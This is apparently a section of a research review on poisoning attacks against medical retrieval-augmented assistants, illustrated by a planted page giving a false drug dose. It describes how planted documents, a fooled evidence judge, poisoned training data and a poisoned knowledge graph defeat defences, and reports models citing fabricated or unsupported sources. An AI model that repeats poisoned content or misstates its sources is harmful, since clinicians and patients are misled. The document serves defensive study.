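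Med-TrustRouter avoids collapsing on any one question set by changing strategy. It treated the evidence as trustworthy for 99% of PubMedQA questions and fell back on memory for about half of the Med-Adv questions. A majority vote among the same five candidates averaged 75.8% and fell to 59.8% on its worst set, so the method of choosing an answer matters as well as the extra calls.

Med-TrustRouter's advantage is narrower than the table suggests. Its average lead over InstructRAG could be due to chance. InstructRAG's worst score came from a set of 97 questions with false reasoning, and InstructRAG beat Med-TrustRouter on all five sets without it. An assistant that receives only retrieved passages might therefore do as well with InstructRAG, which needs one call. Gated Verify, a simple fixed rule in the same study, also reached 61.9% on its worst set, closer to Med-TrustRouter than any method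 in the table.

In the *GuardRAG* tests with GPT-4o, attacks on InstructRAG succeeded 22–27% of the time with three planted documents per question and 78–87% with five. The rates for RobustRAG rose only from 24–30% to 30–37%, though with five planted documents, attacks succeeded more often than with no defence on two of the three datasets. All such methods start work only after the planted document is in the collection, as Zhurekbay and colleagues point out, and none of them makes it safe to leave the document there.

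### When the judge is fooled

On the data used to develop Med-TrustRouter, the evidence judge separated false passages from PubMedQA abstracts with 93–94% accuracy. The controller depends heavily on the judge's signals. In one run, removing them lowered the controller's worst score from 68.2% to 56.0%.

That accuracy may not carry over to a hospital. The genuine passages were research abstracts and the false ones were written by a language model, so the judge could have succeeded partly by recognising the type of text. It was even instructed not to reject a real abstract just because the result was narrow or surprising. With dalvoxine, the judge would have to tell a genuine guideline paragraph from a false one in the same style, and it might reject the genuine one if its training ended before the committee halved the limit.

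If a new kind of attack fooled the judge, the system could perform worse than the model does on its own, though Zhang, Zeng and Xin expect performance to fall towards that level but not below it. Once the judge marks a false passage as trustworthy, the controller skips the safety test and chooses an answer based on outside material. When the researchers flipped some of the judge's verdicts at random, accuracy declined gradually, but an attacker would aim for the specific error that makes the controller skip the test.

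The default also didn't prevent all harm when the judge worked normally. Across the four sets with false material, the controller replaced 4.0–12.9% of the model's correct answers with wrong ones. On the harder of the two sets with false passages, it lost eight correct answers and corrected four wrong ones, which left its accuracy at 68.2%, compared with 72.9% for memory alone.

### When the model doesn't know the answer

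Falling back on the model's memory protects the doctor only if that memory is correct. It usually was for Med-Adv's exam-style questions. But this default would be useless for a local protocol that wasn't in the model's training data, and it could be dangerous for dalvoxine, because a model trained on the old guideline would fall back on 80 mg.

Med-TrustRouter always gives one of its five candidates, although declining to answer would be safer. *Cordon-MAS* (2026), which restricts how information from the passages can reach the answer, lets the assistant say that it lacks enough reliable evidence. It cut the average attack success rate on five datasets from 27.5% to 2.1%, compared with 14.3% for RobustRAG. When there was no attack, it answered only 60% of the questions and got 78–86% of those right, or 47–52% of all the questions. Ordinary RAG answered everything and got about 53% right,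 so the main difference was that most wrong answers became refusals.

A poor defence can also look effective because the assistant refuses to answer. In *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge*, a defence in the retrieval layer cut attack success to 2.3%, and the assistant still answered 86% of the poisoned questions correctly. Adding a check when the model wrote its answer cut attack success to zero, but the assistant then refused 77% of those questions and answered only 19% correctly, compared with 42% with no defence. The extra check also cut accuracy on unpoisoned questions from 92% to 32%.

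## Checking the answer against its sources

After the assistant writes an answer, software or the doctor can compare it with the sources it cites. Peng and Feng (2026), in *When fluency outpaces provenance*, divide this comparison into three checks: whether the cited source is real, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is good enough evidence for the patient and decision at hand. The planted dalvoxine page passes the first two checks, since it exists and gives 80 mg as the limit.

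### Does the source exist?

*Fabricated citations*, an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers, cites earlier studies which estimated that 30–69% of the references language models produce on biomedical subjects are fabricated.

Retrieval makes invented citations easy to catch, because software can reject any citation that isn't on the list of passages the assistant retrieved. In the expert evaluation by Kim and colleagues, this check would have stopped every reference that Llama-3.1-8B added from outside the supplied passages.

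But the check covers only the assistant's own citations. The audit found that invented references also appear in peer-reviewed papers, and at a growing rate. An assistant could therefore cite a real paper for a claim that is based on a study nobody carried out. A developer would also have to check the reference lists of the papers in the knowledge base to find such cases.

### Does the source support the claim?

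A support check works best on single claims. Suppose the assistant writes that the limit for dalvoxine is 40 mg a day, including for patients with kidney disease, and cites the current guideline. If the guideline supports the limit but doesn't mention kidney disease, a check of the whole sentence could miss the unsupported claim. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* argues for checking each claim separately because answers based on retrieved documents can still contain invented statements.

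In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran such a check with a program called SourceCheckup. They tested seven models on 800 common medical questions and checked 58,000 pairs of statements and cited sources. Depending on the model, the sources did not fully support 50–90% of the answers, and sometimes contradicted them. Independent assessments by doctors backed up these results. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements and nearly half of the answers lacked full support.

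Those two figures for GPT-4o suggest that unsupported statements cluster in certain answers. If they were spread at random, only 0.7⁵ ≈ 17% of five-statement answers would be fully supported, but more than half of GPT-4o's answers were. Unless most answers were very short, a doctor who finds one unsupported statement therefore has reason to distrust the rest of that answer. The models are now old, but Google's AI Overviews still had much the same problem in September 2026.

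#### Right answers without support

An answer can be correct even when its source doesn't support it. Liang, Sheffield and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, measured how often this happens. The team works at the library of the National Institutes of Health and the US National Library of Medicine, which runs PubMed.

They chose a task for which human answers already existed. In a systematic review, reviewers judge how likely each trial's methods were to distort its result, which they call the risk of bias. The team took 97 trials from a 2023 review of mental health programmes run by primary-level and community health workers. GPT-5, o3-mini and GPT-3.5 read each trial report, answered a standard set of questions about its methods, and explained their answers. The check then had three steps:

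1. Software split the trial report into overlapping passages of 1,400 characters.
2. The keyword retriever BM25 found the five passages that best matched the question, the model's answer and its explanation.
3. GPT-5 compared the answer with those passages and chose one of four verdicts: supported, contradicted, not found or out of scope. It also had to quote the text behind its verdict.

The models mostly agreed with the human reviewers on a simplified scale that ignored how severe the risk was. This agreement is 90–98% in the abstract, but only 78–83% in the detailed results for two of the five kinds of bias. The trial reports supported 60–65% of the answers. GPT-5's overall conclusion matched the reviewers' for every trial, but the check found support for only about 63% of those conclusions.

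Liang and colleagues call the unsupported answers hallucinations, which is too strong for some of them. Support rates rose when the judge received five passages instead of one, so it may not have been shown the evidence for some answers. Some judgements also depend on what a report leaves out, such as how researchers assigned patients to groups, and a quotation can't show that something is missing. The results also varied with the choice of judge, as GPT-3.5 put many more answers in the "out of scope" group than GPT-5 did.

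A check based on embeddings needed less compute but barely worked. The median similarity between the model's explanation and the best passage was 0.49 for supported answers and 0.46 for the others. The same weakness lets two dalvoxine passages with different doses score nearly the same in a search.

When the researchers set GPT-5 to reason as little as possible, the share of supported answers fell from 65.5% to 55.9%, and agreement with the human reviewers fell from 89.5% to 77.7%. A hospital that chooses a faster setting for its assistant should therefore retest its citations.

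#### The passage that shaped the answer

A support check examines the cited passage, but a different passage may have shaped the answer. *ProvenAI* tests for this by removing the retrieved documents one at a time and generating the answer again. It scores each document as follows:

influence = 0.8 × change in the answer's wording + 0.2 × change in its citations

Each change ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

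In the study's one worked example, a small model received ten documents and correctly answered that two film directors had the same nationality. It cited the right two documents, so an ordinary citation check gave it a perfect score. But according to the influence measure, the answer depended substantially on only one of the cited documents and on seven of the eight uncited ones.

This example is weaker than it looks. The average influence of the ten documents was 0.97, so the lowest score must have been at least 0.65. Removing almost any document led the model to rewrite nearly the whole answer, which may only mean that its wording was unstable. The study of drug advertisements gives better evidence that uncited text can shape an answer, because the advertisements changed the models' choices but most of the explanations did not mention them.

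Testing ten documents this way requires generating 11 answers per question, and *ProvenAI* left the step out of its main run of 7,405 questions. A hospital could use it only to investigate known errors. If removing one passage changes the dalvoxine answer from 80 mg back to 40 mg, the maintainers have probably found the cause. Two planted copies could defeat the test because removing either one would leave the other.

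### An answer faithful to a false source

A support check assumes that the passage is true. For dalvoxine, it can give four results:

| Cited passage | The answer gives 40 mg | The answer gives 80 mg |
|---|---|---|
| Current guideline (40 mg) | Supported and right | Contradicted and wrong |
| Planted page (80 mg) | Contradicted but right | Supported but wrong |

The check catches the error when it uses the current guideline, but if it uses the planted page, it approves the dangerous dose and rejects the safe one. It may also make the false answer more convincing by attaching a word-for-word quotation. In Feretzakis and Papaspyridis's test of signed knowledge packs, comparing answers with the retrieved text stopped only one of 14 planted answers.

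If an answer faithfully repeats a poisoned source, "supported" is the correct verdict, so a better judge wouldn't catch the poisoning. The check is still useful for catching invented and misread claims, but a hospital shouldn't count it as a defence against poisoning.

### Is the source adequate for the decision?

A source can exist and support a claim but still be an inadequate basis for treating a patient. According to Peng and Feng, adequacy depends on the study's design, its date, the patients it covers and the authority of the institution behind it. Software can check some of this if maintainers have stored a provenance record and an evidence grade with each passage. If those records are correct, the old dalvoxine edition would fail the check because of its date, and the planted page would fail because of its publisher.

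Checking whether a source suits a particular patient is harder to automate. A trial in healthy adults may support a dose but still be a poor guide for a frail 85-year-old. The assistant would need to know the patient's details and recognise which ones matter.

A doctor who doubts an answer might ask a second assistant. Peng and Feng warn that agreement between assistants may not be independent confirmation, because both may have retrieved the same documents. They acknowledge having little direct evidence on how often this happens. If both assistants found the old limit on the same university teaching page, the doctor would still have only one source.

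An adequate answer can also become inadequate later. A doctor may have copied "80 mg" into a patient's notes before the committee halved the limit, and correcting the knowledge base won't change those notes. Peng and Feng propose that assistants record when they generated each answer, when they retrieved its sources, and what has been corrected since and why. Nobody has yet tested their framework as a whole.

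### Checking against independent knowledge

A checker needs information from outside an answer's source to catch a false answer that the source supports. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents such a check for models with poisoned training data. The same check could also help with poisoned retrieval.

#### The attack that benchmarks missed

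The team simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular dataset for training language models. The dataset includes both moderated sources, such as PubMed abstracts, and unmoderated ones, such as Common Crawl's web pages. About 27.4% of its medical concepts came from unmoderated web sources, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025).

Alber and colleagues had a commercial model write 50,000 false medical articles for less than $100, according to their supplement. They then trained models of 1.3 and 4 billion parameters, tiny by commercial standards, on text in which false articles replaced some of the genuine material. They reviewed hundreds of passages by hand to see how often the models produced harmful content.

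Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with misinformation made a model more likely to spread medical errors. In a dataset of 100 billion tokens, that is a million tokens, or about 1,700 articles averaging 600 tokens each. Artsi and colleagues report that harmful responses increased by 4.8%, so the effect was modest.

The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on open benchmarks that researchers routinely use for medical models, including MedQA, PubMedQA and MedMCQA. These benchmarks cover a broad range of medicine, so they may contain few questions about the subjects an attacker has chosen. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* similarly reports that researchers implanted false biomedical facts by changing 1.1% of a model's weights, without hurting its performance on other biomedical tasks.

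The same could happen with a knowledge base. A hospital that tests its assistant with a standard medical exam after each update would miss the planted dalvoxine page unless the exam included a question about dalvoxine's dose.

#### How the screen works

Alber and colleagues checked the models' output against a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between concepts, such as "aspirin – treats – headache". The screen works in three steps:

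1. GPT-4 extracts the medical claims from the text and puts each into the same three-part form.
2. An embedding model matches the terms to entries in the graph, so that "high blood pressure" and "hypertension" count as the same concept.
3. Software looks for the claimed link in the graph and flags the claim if it can't find one.

The main graph, BIOS, had 21,706 concepts and 416,302 links after the team removed synonyms. With it, the screen caught 91.9% of harmful content and had an F1 of 85.7%. F1 combines recall R, the share of harmful content that the screen catches, with precision P, the share of flagged content that is actually harmful:

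F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The published figures therefore imply a precision of

P = (F1 × R) / (2R − F1) = (0.857 × 0.919) / (1.838 − 0.857) ≈ 0.80

About one in five of the screen's flags was a false alarm, and the proportion would be much higher in a hospital where harmful answers are rare. If half of the test material was harmful, the screen must have wrongly flagged about 23% of the harmless half. At that rate, if only one answer in 100 were harmful, the screen would flag about 22 harmless ones. A doctor who saw that many warnings would probably start to ignore them.

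#### Why it could catch poisoned retrieval

The screen examines only the finished text, so it doesn't matter whether a false claim came from training or from a retrieved passage. Suppose a planted page states that dalvoxine is safe in pregnancy, and the assistant repeats this. A support check would approve the answer because the page supports it, but the screen would flag it if the graph lists pregnancy as a reason not to give the drug.

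NYU Langone, the hospital system where the project's senior researcher works, describes the screen as independent of the model, fast enough to run in near-real time, and easy to run on consumer hardware. However, the main version relied on GPT-4 to extract the claims. The published detection rates are for poisoned models, so they don't show how well the screen would work on answers based on poisoned passages.

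#### Where it fails

The screen would probably miss the false dalvoxine dose. A graph that links drugs to diseases and side effects may contain no daily limits, so the software would have nothing to compare with "80 mg". A hospital could add a table of maximum doses, but the table would have to come from a different source than the guideline library, because if both came from the old edition, both would list the same wrong dose.

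New findings cause the opposite problem. A graph compiled last year has no links for a drug approved this year, so the screen would flag true statements about it. The screen could also pass a statement recommending a treatment that a recent trial has discredited, because the graph still contains the old link.

Even an official reference can have large gaps. The screen recognised only about 11% of true relationships when the researchers tried it with the UMLS Metathesaurus, which the National Institutes of Health maintains to connect medical vocabularies. The Metathesaurus has few links other than synonyms and doesn't link appendicitis to appendectomy, the operation to treat it.

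The graph may also contain false links. Software compiled BIOS from PubMed abstracts and PubMed Central articles, so BIOS could pick up errors from the same papers as a medical knowledge base. Yang, Xu and colleagues showed in *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* how an attacker could exploit this. They used graphs built from medical literature to rank possible links between drugs and diseases. Adding one malicious abstract moved 71.3% of the targeted pairs from the top 1,000 into the top ten.

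That experiment measured rankings rather than whether a screen would accept a false claim, and a real attacker would need to get the abstract into the literature. But it shows that being separate software doesn't make a graph independent. If a hospital builds its knowledge base and its graph from the same papers, one false paper could lead the assistant to a wrong answer and also cause the graph to confirm it.

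### The clinician as the final check

#### What the rules require

Under US law, decision-support software for health professionals isn't regulated as a medical device if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that the software is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets the criteria. This nonbinding guidance was issued on 29 January and replaced a version from three weeks earlier. FDA still listed it as final in September 2026.

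The agency recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by describing, in the software or its labelling, the intended use, the patient population, the required inputs, and how they built and validated the algorithm, according to the law firm Frier Levitt. The agency will also consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is, National Law Review reports. Urgency matters because a doctor in an emergency has little time to read a guideline. Software that analyses medical images fails a different criterion, so an assistant that retrieves similar X-rays couldn't use this exemption.

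The fourth criterion concerns what the software is meant to let clinicians do. It doesn't require evidence that clinicians open the sources or would recognise a false one.

A second US requirement is about to end. Since January 2025, certified health-record software with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to give users 31 "source attributes", according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These include who built and funded the tool, what data it was trained on, how well it performs and how its developer will maintain it.

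On 26 October 2026, the federal health IT office, ONC, finalised a rule that removes these AI "model cards" (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). The proposal, which Landi (2026) calls a sweeping overhaul in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria; the final rule removes 14. Most of it takes effect 60 days after publication, on 27 December, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), so the old requirement still formally applied in early December.

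Despite their name, source attributes describe the tool, not the documents behind each answer. A doctor couldn't have learned from them that a dalvoxine passage was out of date. Removing them takes away useful information about how developers test and maintain their products, but changes little for someone trying to verify a particular citation.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to include, where appropriate, measures against data poisoning, which it describes as attempts to manipulate training data. A passage planted in a knowledge base isn't training data, so this wording doesn't clearly cover it. The article also requires resilience against outsiders who exploit a system's vulnerabilities to change its output, which seems to fit planted passages better.

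#### Whether clinicians catch bad sources

No published study seems to have measured how often clinicians open an assistant's sources or notice when one is false, but the indirect evidence isn't encouraging.

In the interview study *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, primary care doctors in the United States and the Netherlands described how they checked a model's answers. They relied on their own knowledge and gut feeling, reread the answer, or challenged the model with more questions. Some looked at the references, which gave them a sense of security. One used Perplexity because it shows its sources.

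These habits would catch an absurd answer, but they could easily fail with dalvoxine. A doctor who learned the old limit would think 80 mg looked right. If the doctor challenged the assistant, it could quote the planted page in support of the dose, and the page would look like a guideline to anyone who opened it.

Doctors also don't always benefit when a model is right. Artsi and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed cases with or without a language model. Access to the model didn't significantly improve their accuracy, although the model alone scored 90%. Artsi and colleagues also warn of automation bias, in which good experiences with a tool lead people to trust it blindly. Users may therefore check an assistant less carefully after it has answered hundreds of questions correctly, even when it retrieves a false page.

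Thorough checking takes time that clinicians rarely have. *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt* describes a manual method for checking an answer but acknowledges that patients and clinicians are unlikely to use it routinely. Peng and Feng suggest that when checking is hard, citations may act as a "stopping cue", so that people see a reference and look no further. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

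A better-designed assistant could reduce the work of checking by showing the exact sentence behind a dose, with the guideline's edition and date beside it, so that the doctor wouldn't have to search a long document or get past a paywall. The edition and date would also help the doctor spot the old dalvoxine edition. To catch the planted page, the doctor would still need to check the dose on the committee's own website or the official drug label, because the assistant's link leads back to the attacker's text.
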